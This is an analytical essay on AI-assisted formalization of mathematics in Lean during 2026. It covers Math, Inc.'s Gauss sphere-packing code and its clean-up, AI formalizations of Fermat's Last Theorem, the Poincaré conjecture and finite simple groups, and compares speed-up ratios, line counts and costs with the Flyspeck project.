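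The series $E_2$ and `bContourWeight` illustrate the difference. People on the project defined $E_2$ and proved its basic properties, and it is now in mathlib, where anyone who works on modular forms can use it without knowing anything about sphere packing. Other projects are unlikely to need `bContourWeight`.

Some formalizers care even more about the process than about the library. In Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), the mathlib maintainer Filippo Nuccio argues that understanding is the content of what formalizers produce. If so, a proof written without anyone understanding it lacks its main content. But people can also learn from a proof after a machine has found it. David Renshaw, who had helped check the Gauss code, compared it to the chess games of the AI system AlphaZero, which experts later analysed for other players.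 He hoped the project's leaders would write a similar commentary. One promising subject would be how Gauss deformed the contours.

### The plan to merge the code in small pieces

The maintainers discussed what to do with pull request 341 at a packathon on 24 February, and Hariharan posted a summary afterwards. It was too long to merge, so they marked it as a draft to make sure that nobody merged it by accident. Math, Inc. would split it into three drafts, one for each maintainer who was to review them:

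- modular forms, for Birkbeck
- the magic function, for Hariharan
- the inequalities, for Lee

The maintainers would never merge these drafts either. Volunteers would pick a few related theorems from one draft, edit and shorten them, and submit them as a new pull request. They would list Gauss as a co-author unless they had replaced its proof completely. Each time the maintainers merged one of these, Math, Inc. would update the draft it came from. Meanwhile Hariharan would go back to reviewing older pull requests and merge them instead of the Gauss code wherever they were better.

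Hariharan asked for pull requests of a few hundred lines, and never more than 1,000. The Gauss pull request had about 50,000 lines. Splitting it up would have taken about 50 pull requests even at the upper limit, and more than 160 at 300 lines each. Editing would have reduced the number, but people would still have had to read and judge all of the code first.

Poiroux ran into problems within two days when trying to make the split. The three parts depended on one another's new material, so they would not compile separately. Gauss had also moved the code to a newer version of Lean and to its module system, a newer way of organizing files. Files that use this system cannot import files that do not, so the rest of the project would have to switch first.

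Poiroux suggested two ways to deal with the dependencies. The drafts could build on one another in a fixed order, but then nobody could merge anything about the magic function until the work on modular forms was complete. Or each draft could contain placeholders for what it needed from the others. In Lean, `sorry` works well as a placeholder for a missing proof but badly for a missing definition, because it leaves proofs with no definition to unfold. The Gauss proofs had so few supporting lemmas that they had to unfold definitions often, so the lack of an API probably made the code harder to split up as well as to reuse.

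Birkbeck wanted to switch the project to the module system first and then make as many small pull requests as possible, even if some had to wait for others.

### How far the clean-up had come by December 2026

On 16 October 2026, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the team had found cleaning up the Gauss code more trouble than it was worth. It turned out to be better to throw the code away and write a good formalization, "still with ample help from AI".

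None of the post's seven authors maintains the sphere packing project, but Avigad supervises Hariharan's doctorate, so he is probably well informed about it. The post doesn't give figures for how much of the code the team had tried to clean up or how long it spent doing so. It also uses the episode to argue against formalizing mathematics in a hurry, and its tone is much harsher than the maintainers'. It states that Math, Inc. "tried to hijack" the project and that the result contributed nothing to mathematics beyond a demonstration of the technology.

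That last claim seems too strong. Even if the team keeps none of the code, it now knows that its definitions are good enough to prove the theorem and that every gap in the blueprint can be filled. It also has a worked-out solution to the contour problem. But none of this gives other mathematicians a library they can use.

The maintainers had allowed for such a change in their paper. Hariharan and colleagues write that they might still use new proofs for parts of the project, and that the inequalities "will be proved" in pull request 331, which is older than the Gauss one and follows Lee's argument. So they already planned to use a different proof for one of the three main parts.

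There is no public count of how much of the final version is in place, and the team was still working on it in mid-October. The maintainers had promised a second, technical blog post about what they and Gauss had each done, and a fuller paper once the project was finished. Neither seems to have appeared by early December. The October post is only about dimension 8, and there is no sign of a similar effort for the roughly 120,000 lines of the 24-dimensional proof.

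Math, Inc. says the team estimated that dimension 8 would take another six months without the new Gauss, which would have meant finishing around the end of July. The library version the team wanted was still not ready in October, eight and a half months after Gauss finished. Gauss does not seem to have brought that version forward by much, and the team spent some of those months on code it then discarded. This does not show that Gauss slowed the project down, because the estimate may have been too optimistic and the work was less urgent once the theorem had a formal proof.

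### Formalizing first and tidying later

Math, Inc. itself wrote in its announcement that a formal proof that compiles "is not the end of the story", and that organizing, integrating and maintaining formal proofs will be harder and more important. It presented Gauss's clean-up of its own code as a first step. So the company and its critics disagreed less about the goal than about whether a rough proof is a good way to start.

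Asher (2026) argues in *Formalize everything, now!* that formalization should move fast because machines will soon produce more mathematics than people can read and can build only on what is already formal. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The argument is short, but it uses class field theory, a large body of number theory that mathlib did not contain. A formal proof that assumed two results from this theory took about 33,000 lines, and one that assumed nothing took 1.2 million. Asher wants mathematicians to do this kind of work once, for everyone, by formalizing all known mathematics.

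However, he concedes much of what the critics say about existing projects. He names sphere packing as one of several that each rebuilt background mathematics in incompatible forms, most of which never reach mathlib. He is arguing for working fast, but not for leaving the cleanup until later. He wants a coordinated project, which Lichtman had proposed, to build one library in which each concept has a single definition.

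Other teams do leave building a library until later. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), about a famous theorem on three-dimensional spaces, lists turning the material into a maintained library as future work. Finishing the proof first helps because Lean can then recheck it after every change, so people can reorganize it without worrying that they have broken the argument.

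Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues think the risks are greater. They write that a bad formalization of known results is worse than none, because it uses up money and removes the incentive to make a good one. Sphere packing supports only part of this. The Gauss code was of little use as a first draft, but the team started again anyway.

Delay can also cause less visible damage. In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) describes connecting two large bodies of Lean code to formalize a theorem that links modular functions to the largest of the exceptional finite symmetry groups. Guu worries about "semantic debt", which builds up when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. The code keeps compiling, but its users gradually lose track of which mathematical claims they can rely on. The 8-dimensional code had little of this debt because people had written the key definitions.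 The risk is greater for the 24-dimensional code, since its definition of the Leech lattice presumably came from Gauss.

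## During 2026: other large proofs formalized in days or weeks

Gauss's times of five days and two weeks were unusual in early 2026, but not by the autumn. By then, other AI systems had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, the Poincaré conjecture and the classification of finite simple groups, doing most of the work on each in less than a month. One researcher had also formalized much of a topology textbook in two weeks, shortly before Gauss finished dimension 8.

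The developers describe these projects in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026), in Anthropic's announcement of September 2026, in FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) and in Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The main facts are:

| | General topology | Fermat's Last Theorem | Poincaré conjecture | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
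| Published | January | September | September | October |
| Input | 241 pages of a textbook | a simplified account of Wiles's proof | a book of over 500 pages | a blueprint for a proof of about 15,000 pages |
| Human part | one researcher set up the system and its prompts | one researcher gave occasional instructions | three AI developers and several volunteer mathematicians | a company's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |
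| Elapsed time | two weeks for most of the code | 11 days | half a month for the main body | 24 days |
| Lines | 130,000 | 13 million | 3.2 million | 43.1 million |
| Checked with | Megalodon | Lean and comparator | Lean and comparator | Lean |

### A topology textbook

In November 2025, Josef Urban, who co-wrote the official Flyspeck account, began formalizing the general topology in a standard textbook by James Munkres. General topology covers ideas such as continuity and connectedness without relying on distances. Urban set up a long-running loop in which a language model wrote formal text, a fast proof checker called Megalodon checked it, and the model used the results to continue. The models were mostly ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the subscriptions for the two busiest weeks cost about $100.

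The project produced about 30,000 lines in its first month and 130,000 in the next two weeks, so the pace rose from roughly 1,000 lines a day to more than 9,000. By 4 January 2026 it had over 1,500 lemmas and theorems, but it did not yet cover the whole book.

A later project did cover all 39 sections, in Isabelle. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) reports 24 active days of work, 806 formal results and no remaining gaps. The team had the model leave proofs blank at first and fill them in afterwards. About 83% of the interaction with the model was automated. People stepped in mainly to correct recurring problems, such as the model choosing easy goals and leaving the hard ones.

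Munkres wrote for students, so the book spells out most of its proofs and relies on few outside results. That makes it much easier to formalize than a research paper, so the autumn projects are better evidence about research-level proofs.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appeared in 1995 and is 129 pages long. Kevin Buzzard has led a project to formalize a proof in Lean since 2024, with a five-year grant of £1 million. Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the grant proposal promised only to reduce the theorem to mathematics known in the 1980s. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized a complete proof in 11 days.

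Dozens of Claude agents worked together, following Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument. Buzzard's project uses a more modern proof, so Claude was not completing that project the way Gauss had completed the dimension 8 one. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who ran the experiment, occasionally told the agents what to work on, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". These instructions were the only mathematical input from people during the run.

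The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded once Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, which agents use to decide what to prove next. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compiling. It also keeps a plain-language description of every statement so that agents can find and reuse one another's results.

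Flyspeck's contributors had also divided their work by formal statements. In the Fermat project, people provided the system for dividing the work, and the agents did nearly all the rest.

Anthropic does not make clear whether the 11 days include the failed attempts, which produced about 7% of the finished code, excluding boilerplate.

Anthropic reports how much computing was involved, which Math, Inc. has not done for Gauss. The agents generated about six billion tokens (words or parts of words), an average of about 6,300 a second over 11 days. They used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic does not state the cost, and Buzzard wonders whether the company spent more than the £1 million grant.

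In another experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize a smaller theorem, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Buzzard compiled the Fermat code and confirmed that it passes the checks. The new argument covers only prime exponents of 17 or more, but Chris Birkbeck, one of the sphere-packing maintainers, and three colleagues had already formalized a result that covers the smaller odd primes. Buzzard still plans to add basic objects of modern number theory to mathlib and to write a guide that lets people explore the modern proof. Similarly, after Gauss finished dimension 8, the sphere-packing team had a verified theorem but still had to build a library.

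### The Poincaré conjecture

The Poincaré conjecture states that every closed three-dimensional space in which any loop can shrink to a point is topologically the same as the three-dimensional sphere. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002 and 2003 in three preprints that total fewer than 70 pages and leave out many details. John Morgan and Gang Tian later filled in those details in a book of more than 500 pages.

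FrenzyMath, a group at Peking University, mainly followed that book. Its three AI developers all had mathematical training and used commercially available language models. The models and servers together cost less than $30,000. Lean's libraries lacked much of the necessary geometry, topology and theory of differential equations, so the project had to formalize that too.

FrenzyMath's half a month covers "the main body of the formalization", and the group does not give a time for the whole. Ziyang Qin, Yuan Liao, Ayush Khaitan and Bennett Chow had released another, independent Lean formalization of the same theorem earlier that day.

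FrenzyMath concedes that its code is still far from the quality a reusable library needs.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are for whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen infinite families called groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles.

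The company Axiom Math formalized the theorem with dozens of AI agents. People contributed more to this project than to the Fermat one. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, name 31 contributors, including Bhavik Mehta, who had supervised Hariharan's master's thesis on sphere packing. The team also gave the agents a blueprint to start from. If all 31 had worked full time for the 24 days, they would have done about two work-years of labour. The real figure for those days is probably lower, but neither figure includes any earlier work on the blueprint and the software.

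Parts of the published proof were wrong, so the agents could not simply translate it. Most of the mistakes were minor, such as typographical errors and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the literature. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the team found another route. The project also produced a new result in group theory. Flyspeck had likewise found and repaired a gap in a published proof, whereas Buzzard's impression is that the Fermat formalization follows the literature faithfully and adds nothing to it.

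On 4 November Axiom released another large formalization, about 16 million lines long, of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry with about 7,500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes it as a single reusable library in which every formal item is linked to the matching passage of the original. The sphere-packing team had wanted this kind of result from Gauss but did not get it. So far, the description of the Stacks library comes only from Axiom.

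### Why 13 million lines measure neither difficulty nor progress

The four projects in the table differ more than 300-fold in lines of code but only about twofold in elapsed time. The amount of code depends heavily on how many agents people run in parallel. The 24-dimensional packing proof has about 120,000 lines, less than 1% of the Fermat proof, yet Gauss took longer over it than Claude took over Fermat's Last Theorem, so line count and elapsed time would rank the difficulty of the two proofs in opposite orders.

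Claude proved 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them. The Fermat code is more than five times as long as mathlib but has only about a tenth as many theorems. It averages about 440 lines per theorem, compared with about 8 in mathlib.

Part of this gap probably comes from different counting methods. Anthropic may have counted only the statements in the Prove2Me graph and left out small helper lemmas. Axiom counts every named item, including definitions, for a total of 2.05 million items averaging about 21 lines each.

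Several things can make code longer without making the theorem any harder:

- Some of the lines are boilerplate, standard text that recurs from file to file. Anthropic's way of giving the 7% figure implies this, but the company does not say how much there is.
- Leftovers from failed attempts count too. If most of the 13 million lines are not boilerplate, 7% is more than 800,000 lines, which is longer than the whole of Flyspeck.
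- The library may lack background that the proof needs. Wiles could cite earlier research, but Claude had to formalize what mathlib did not contain, and Buzzard describes the result as covering thousands of pages of literature. Dividing the 13 million lines by the 129 pages of Wiles's paper gives about 100,000 lines per page. For Flyspeck and Hales's 300-page text, the figure is about 1,700.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have been far shorter if mathlib had already contained this background.

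The topology projects show how much the length of a formalization depends on the software and the style of proof. The Isabelle version of the whole textbook has 85,472 lines, while Urban's version of only part of it has 160,000. One likely reason is that the Isabelle team made heavy use of Sledgehammer, a tool that searches for proofs automatically, so a single line could replace many. Even within Urban's project, length is a poor guide to difficulty. Urysohn's lemma took 3,000 lines and Urysohn's metrization theorem took 2,000, although the usual proof of the theorem depends on the lemma.

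Line counts are just as poor a measure of progress. A project can grow by a million lines and still lack its hardest step, or improve by shrinking, as the sphere-packing code did when Gauss cleaned it up. Extra length also makes code slower to work with. Buzzard found that the Fermat code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib, even on a machine with 96 processor cores. Moving from file to file could be slow even with 500 gigabytes of memory, so Anthropic supplied web pages for browsing the proof.

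### Checking a proof that nobody can read in full

No one will read 13 million lines, so trust in the proof depends on the kernel and on the statement of the theorem. A person writes the intended statement separately, and comparator checks that the finished code proves exactly that statement and uses only the permitted axioms. FrenzyMath reports that an independent kernel also rechecked its proof.

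This works best when the statement can be written using only mathlib. Mathlib already contained a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and comparator confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement. FrenzyMath also wrote its statement of the Poincaré conjecture using only mathlib. In both cases, a reader can ignore every definition that the AI system introduced in its proof.

The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check in this way, because the theorem has to describe the 16 families and the 26 sporadic groups. Someone has to compare those descriptions with the usual ones, as with the Leech lattice in dimension 24. A textbook requires even more reading because it has no single final theorem. Anyone relying on Urban's version has to compare each statement they use with the book.

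Comparator could not catch the July 2026 kernel bug, but all three Lean projects in the table came out after the fix, so anyone can recheck them with a corrected kernel.

### The Kepler conjecture in Lean

An AI formalization of the Kepler conjecture would be the only like-for-like comparison with Flyspeck. The conjecture is one of the problems in lean-eval, a public benchmark of theorems that are hard to formalize but mostly have known proofs. According to lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a program called comparator checks each solution automatically, and the code does not have to be readable or reusable. The organizers hoped that public AI models would be unable to solve most of the problems at launch.

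AI systems have since solved many of them. By late November 2026, lean-eval listed 264 problems as solved by Axiom's system, Axiom Prover. Several are closely related to sphere packing. One is a later theorem by the five mathematicians who proved the 24-dimensional case. It shows that certain functions in dimensions 8 and 24 can be reconstructed from data about them and their Fourier transforms at a particular list of distances, similar to those at which the magic functions vanish. Axiom Prover has also proved the Jordan curve theorem, which the sphere-packing team had managed without.

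The benchmark leaves out the 8-dimensional packing theorem because that theorem has its own project. For the Kepler conjecture, Morrison lists what mathlib lacked: a definition of packing density, Voronoi cells, a framework for the linear programs, and certified interval arithmetic like Flyspeck's. The sphere-packing project has since defined density for any dimension, but that definition is not part of mathlib. The other items are specific to Hales's approach. Checking the nonlinear inequalities alone took Flyspeck about 5,000 CPU hours.

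Morrison's entry outlines the 1998 proof, which uses decomposition stars. Hales's later version, based on Marchal's cells, would probably be a better starting point because he wrote it to be formalized.

The benchmark listed the Kepler conjecture as unsolved in June 2026. No Lean formalization of it had come to light by 5 December 2026.

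## How large the speed-up is, and what explains it

Flyspeck took about 4,225 days, from the middle of January 2003 to 10 August 2014. Gauss finished dimension 8 in five days. The ratio is about 845, but the five days cover only the last part of a project that people had worked on for almost two years. Other comparisons of the same events give ratios from 6 to about 300.

### Ratios of elapsed time

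| Comparison | Calculation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All of Flyspeck with the Gauss run on dimension 8 | 4,225 days ÷ 5 days | 845 |
| All of Flyspeck with the Gauss run on dimension 24 | 4,225 days ÷ 14 days | about 300 |
| All of Flyspeck with both Gauss runs together | 4,225 days ÷ 19 days | about 220 |
| Finishing dimension 8 with existing tools (estimate) and with Gauss | 6 months ÷ 5 days | about 37 |
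| All of Flyspeck with the whole dimension 8 project | 139 months ÷ 23 months | about 6 |

The ratio of 845 is roughly 6 × 140. The whole dimension 8 project took about 700 days, from March 2024 to the announcement in February 2026, which is a sixth of Flyspeck's time. The five days that the new version of Gauss took are a 140th of that. The factor of 140 mostly reflects how late in the project the new version started. If people had left only one day's work for it, the ratio would have been 4,225.

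The ratio of 300 for dimension 24 is more meaningful, because Gauss started from the published paper. But it still compares two different theorems, and Gauss could build on the finished dimension 8 code. Including the five days Gauss spent on that code brings the total to 19 days and lowers the ratio to about 220.

The speed-up also depends on the starting date chosen for Flyspeck. Hales and colleagues date the first major work on the text to 2008. Counted from the middle of that year, Flyspeck took about 2,230 days, 160 times as long as the formalization in dimension 24. This count leaves out the verification of the tame graphs and other early work on the programs, so it understates how long Flyspeck took.

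The best-controlled ratio is 37, because it compares times for the same theorem, the same library and the same unfinished code. Its weak point is the six-month estimate, which Math, Inc. attributes to the project's team without explaining it. The ratio would be 18 if the true figure were three months and 73 if it were a year. The team was already using AI, so the ratio compares a new AI system with people who had help from older ones. People working without AI would presumably have needed longer. But the team would have spent part of the six months making its proofs readable and general, which Gauss did not do.

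The ratio of 6 compares two whole projects, and the five-day run hardly affects it. If the six-month estimate is right, the dimension 8 project would have taken about 29 months without that run, which is still about a fifth of Flyspeck's time (a ratio of 4.8).

### Lines per day

Flyspeck produced 500,000 lines in 20 work-years, or 100 lines per working day if a work-year has 250 days. Gauss added 60,000 lines in five days, or 12,000 a day, which is 120 times Flyspeck's rate.

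These rates have different units. The 100 lines are what one person produced in a working day, and that day includes the time spent rewriting the mathematics. The 12,000 lines are what a whole system produced in 24 hours from a finished blueprint, running an unknown number of copies of its model. It is possible to put everything on the scale of calendar days:

| | Lines | Days | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
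| Flyspeck | 500,000 | 4,225 | 118 |
| Dimension 8 before the five-day run | 20,000 | about 700 | 29 |
| Gauss, dimension 8 | 60,000 | 5 | 12,000 |
| Gauss, dimension 24, before the clean-up | 420,000 | 14 | 30,000 |
| Gauss, dimension 24, after the clean-up | 120,000 | 14 | 8,600 |

This does not make the rates comparable either. The Flyspeck team appears to have worked four times as fast as the dimension 8 team, even though the dimension 8 team had newer software and some help from AI. This is probably because many people on the dimension 8 team were part-time volunteers who wanted short, general proofs for a library. The last two rows describe the same two weeks of work, yet one rate is three and a half times the other.

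Math, Inc. compares Gauss with human projects by line count. It notes in its announcement that the largest human projects rarely exceed about 500,000 lines and can take a decade, and that Gauss now reaches in three weeks a scale that used to require years. This is true of the amount of code. But a line of repetitive code counts as much as a line of a difficult proof, so the line counts don't show that Gauss did 40% of the work of Flyspeck in three weeks.

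### A shorter proof with less calculation

The Kepler text has about 300 pages, and the two papers on dimensions 8 and 24 total 42. Page counts exaggerate the difference in the amount of work, because a research paper cites results that formalizers may have to prove. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, put the Gauss output at 200,000 lines for 40 pages, or 5,000 lines a page. They used AI agents to formalize a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics of more than 500 pages, and needed about 260 lines a page. The textbook gives complete proofs and depends on little outside material.

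By lines of code, Flyspeck is about eight times as long as the dimension 8 proof and four times as long as the dimension 24 proof. At 8,600 lines a day, Gauss would have needed 58 days to write Flyspeck's 500,000 lines, and the speed-up would have been 73-fold instead of 300-fold. This adjustment may be too large, because AI systems can work on many parts of a proof at once, so the time they take doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the proof's length. For example, Claude produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

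The calculations' effect on the speed-up is harder to quantify. The final run to verify the nonlinear inequalities took only 0.15% of Flyspeck's elapsed time, but developing the methods took years. For dimension 24, Gauss had to prove only three inequalities, each in one variable, so its work there is a poor test of how an AI system would handle Flyspeck's inequalities.

A factor of about four for length, plus some extra for the calculations, therefore seems reasonable for human labour. The factor may be smaller for an AI system.

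### A proof that mathematicians had already accepted

Hales had to rewrite much of an uncertified proof while formalizing it, whereas specialists had accepted Viazovska's within days. Hales did most of the rewriting himself. Even if he had worked on it full time for eleven and a half years, it would have taken 11.5 of the project's 20 work-years. The project would have taken 8.5 work-years without it, so the rewriting increased the labour by a factor of at most about 2.4. The true factor was probably below two, because Hales also wrote formal proofs and other papers. The effect on elapsed time could have been larger, since other people had to wait for the revised text.

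This explanation can be tested on newer proofs, but not on the one for dimension 24, which was as well accepted as the one for dimension 8. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes Trellis, a system designed to keep AI agents making steady progress through a formalization. Trellis formalized a new paper by Bradač in about two days, finishing on 30 May 2026, three days after the paper first appeared online. So an AI system can quickly formalize a proof that mathematicians have not spent years checking.

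Bradač's argument may have been correct and clearly written, unlike the 1998 Kepler text. The classification of finite simple groups is better evidence of how faulty sources affect formalization, because Axiom's team had to work around mistakes in the published proof and still finished in 24 days. Errors in a source no longer have to delay a formalization by years, although in this case people had already prepared a blueprint and helped direct the work.

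### Mathlib in place of the libraries of 2003

Flyspeck had to build much of its own geometry and measure theory, while Gauss could use mathlib and the material on modular forms that people had added for the project.

Projects done in Lean before AI systems could write long proofs give a sense of how much modern libraries help. One was the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which set out to validate a recent proof that the mathematician Peter Scholze wanted to be sure of. Scholze proposed it on 5 December 2020, and a team led by Johan Commelin completed it on 14 July 2022 (Lee 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). It took 586 days, about a seventh of Flyspeck's time.

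AI contributed little or nothing to that difference, which must come from some mixture of better software, a larger library, a different proof and a larger or more concentrated group of people. The dimension 8 project was on course for a similar ratio of about 5, with limited help from AI. Together, the changes other than AI therefore seem to account for a factor of roughly 5 to 7, and mathlib is only one of those changes.

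These projects also make a fairer baseline for Gauss than Flyspeck does. The Liquid Tensor Experiment took 42 times as long as the 14 days for dimension 24. The dimension 8 project, at its projected 29 months (about 880 days), would have taken 63 times as long. Both ratios are of the same order as the factor of 37 from the team's estimate. They are rough, because the three theorems differ in difficulty and Gauss reused the code for dimension 8, but all three comparisons suggest that Gauss was a few dozen times faster than people using the same proof assistant.

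It is less clear how much an AI system needs a good library. Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that Lean still lacked the building blocks in many areas, and that the company currently could not formalize proofs in those areas. We cannot tell from dimension 24 whether Gauss could have managed with a less developed library, since it had mathlib there too.

Urban had used a much smaller library in January. The Megalodon library contained only basic set theory and number systems, and Urban calls it virtually unknown, so the language models had probably seen little of it in training. Urban also deleted most of its proofs to shorten the file the models had to read. They still produced 130,000 lines in two weeks. By September, the Poincaré project had also overcome a serious lack of background material in Lean. Mathlib saved Gauss work, but these cases suggest that the speed of AI systems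 does not depend on a library of that size.

### The blueprint, the existing code and other preparation

People's earlier preparation explains most of the ratio of 845, but it cannot explain most of the ratio of 300 for dimension 24, which had no blueprint of its own.

The dimension 24 run still benefited from the about 20,000 lines of code that people had written for dimension 8. At its rate in the dimension 24 run, Gauss would have produced that many lines in a little over two days. Adding that time to the 19 days for both runs gives about 21 days, and Flyspeck took 200 times as long.

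This calculation probably undervalues the human code, which included the definitions that the rest of the proof depends on. Hariharan and colleagues conclude that Gauss's direct use of the code and blueprint shows how much robust definitions and detailed proof strategies matter. Even a short definition can delay a project considerably if it is poorly chosen. Measuring the value of the human code would require giving Gauss the 2016 papers without any of the project's code, and Math, Inc. has not reported such a run.

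The time reported for a formalization can leave out a lot of preparation. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* gives slightly more than two weeks for the main phase, but the team had been preparing since May. Its first attempts were slow and produced disappointing code. An AI system also failed to prove the Hopf–Rinow theorem, a basic result about distances on curved spaces, until a mathematician reorganized the argument.

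In September the team started over with about 90 milestones, each with a precise Lean statement. Agents could then work on many of them in parallel. The project took roughly four months counting from May, about eight times as long as its main phase.

The comparison also treats the time spent building tools inconsistently. Flyspeck's eleven and a half years include work on its programs for checking inequalities and linear programs, but the five days for Gauss exclude the system's own development. Math, Inc. began working with the sphere-packing team in November 2025 and then concentrated on improving its system until January. Counting those three months or so would reduce the ratio for dimension 8 to about 47. Gauss is useful for many other proofs, however, so it would be unfair to count all of its development time toward this one.

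### Many machines at an undisclosed cost

Part of the ratio of 300 reflects Flyspeck's small staff, because elapsed time depends on how many people or machines work at once. Flyspeck had the equivalent of fewer than two full-time people on average. If 20 people could have shared its 20 work-years perfectly, it would have taken one year, and the formalization in dimension 24 would have been only 26 times as fast. No team could have divided the work that well, especially while Hales was still revising the text.

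Two projects that produced the same amount of code give some idea of what extra computing can buy:

| | Urban | Gloeckle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | undergraduate topology | graduate algebraic combinatorics |
| Lines | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| Elapsed time | two weeks | one week |
| Agents | one at a time | about 30,000 over the whole run |
| Cost | about $100 | about $100,000 |

Gloeckle and colleagues spent a thousand times as much as Urban and produced lines twice as fast, but the comparison is imperfect. Urban paid for a subscription, whereas the figure for Gloeckle's project is an estimate based on the price of each unit of text the models processed. Gloeckle's combinatorics agents also reviewed one another's work and proved all 340 of their target results, while Urban's project had not yet covered its whole book.

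Still, the comparison suggests that adding agents does not shorten the work in proportion. Only about one in nine combinatorics agents got its work accepted into the shared code. Agents that the team had to abandon, mostly because of early technical problems, accounted for roughly half the text that the models read. Many others waited in a single queue to add their changes, and the code had often changed by the time their turn came. The team thinks better organization alone could cut the cost by a factor of 3 to 10.

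The cost per line varies too much across these projects to estimate what Gauss cost. Urban's project cost less than a tenth of a cent per line, the Poincaré project just under one cent, and the combinatorics textbook 77 cents. At those rates, the 500,000 lines that Gauss had at its peak would have cost from about $400 to $400,000. Math, Inc. has not disclosed the computing used for the dimension 24 run either.

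Some AI formalizations cost little. Trellis used 35% of one week's allowance on a ChatGPT Pro subscription to formalize Bradač's paper, which is about $16 at the $200 a month that Urban paid. Large amounts of computing may have shortened the Gauss runs, but a formalization can sometimes be finished in days without them. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that even their expensive run cost no more than the salaries of a human team would have.

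### A lower standard for the finished code

The Gauss code was not good enough for the library that the dimension 8 team wanted. If the project counts as finished only when that library exists, it had taken 31 months by mid-October 2026 and was still going. By that measure, Flyspeck took at most 4.5 times as long.

But this standard should also apply to Flyspeck, which ended when its proof was complete and produced mostly lemmas that were too narrow for a library. So code quality explains little of the 845 or 300 figures, although it may explain a good part of the 37.

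The same is true of dimension 24. Like Flyspeck's eleven and a half years, the two weeks are the time it took to produce a verified theorem.

### Which parts of Flyspeck AI would shorten

Faster writing of proof scripts is the most obvious possible explanation for the speed-up. Urban's system wrote a 10,000-line proof of the Tietze extension theorem, a result about extending continuous functions, in about 20 hours. At Flyspeck's average rate, one person would have needed 100 working days to write as many lines. Line counts are a rough measure of work, but the gap is too large for that to account for it.

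AI would also speed up the search for lemmas, which took up much of the time people spent writing Flyspeck's scripts. Agents can search continuously. The combinatorics agents had several tools for searching mathlib, and searching was one of the steps they took between proof attempts.

An AI system might also have helped to revise the text. The revision required new mathematics, such as the switch to Marchal's cells, and in early 2026 one could still doubt whether AI could do this. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Hales notes that a formal proof in Lean accompanied it. A system that can produce such a proof could plausibly simplify a known one, but no one has reported trying this on the Kepler text.

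Combining the pieces might not go much faster. Flyspeck ended up with three libraries for lists, and the combinatorics agents defined one basic data type three times in different chapters. They also wrote two versions of a complicated operation on tables of numbers, and both were wrong. Other agents kept proving lemmas that were true of the faulty versions. They wrote down counterexamples to some false lemmas but did not trace the problem to the definitions, so someone still had to look at the project as a whole.

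AI alone would not shorten the final check of the inequalities, because the proof assistant still has to carry out every step of a proof that an AI system writes. On 2014 hardware this check took 156 hours (6.5 days), longer than the whole Gauss run on dimension 8. Even if the human work on Flyspeck had taken no time, the project would have been at most 650 times as fast, so a ratio of 845 was out of reach for the Kepler proof in that form.

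More processor cores would shorten this run, since most of the inequalities can be checked separately. A better set of inequalities would also shorten it. Hales stresses in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that there was enormous freedom in choosing them and the current set is far from optimal. One suggestion is to calculate bounds around the point where a function is largest, rather than around the centre of each box. Another is to use machine learning to search for a set that takes less time to check. An AI system could therefore reduce the checking time indirectly, by finding a proof that is faster to check.

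### How Hales and others see the change

In October 2026 Hales wrote that autoformalization "has become a practical reality in 2026" and called it the realization of a dream that many people in the field had held for years. He uses Flyspeck as an example of the old way, in which people had to transcribe proofs by hand. He gives figures of 20 work-years for Flyspeck and, later in the article, 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem, but does not calculate a speed-up.

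Hales defines autoformalization as AI reading a paper and producing the formal proof. The list of milestones includes the dimension 24 result as an autoformalization, but Hales calls the dimension 8 result only a "completed formalization". This distinction matches the evidence about how much people had prepared in each case. The list also includes ATLAS, in which a group at Meta formalized large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks by May 2026.

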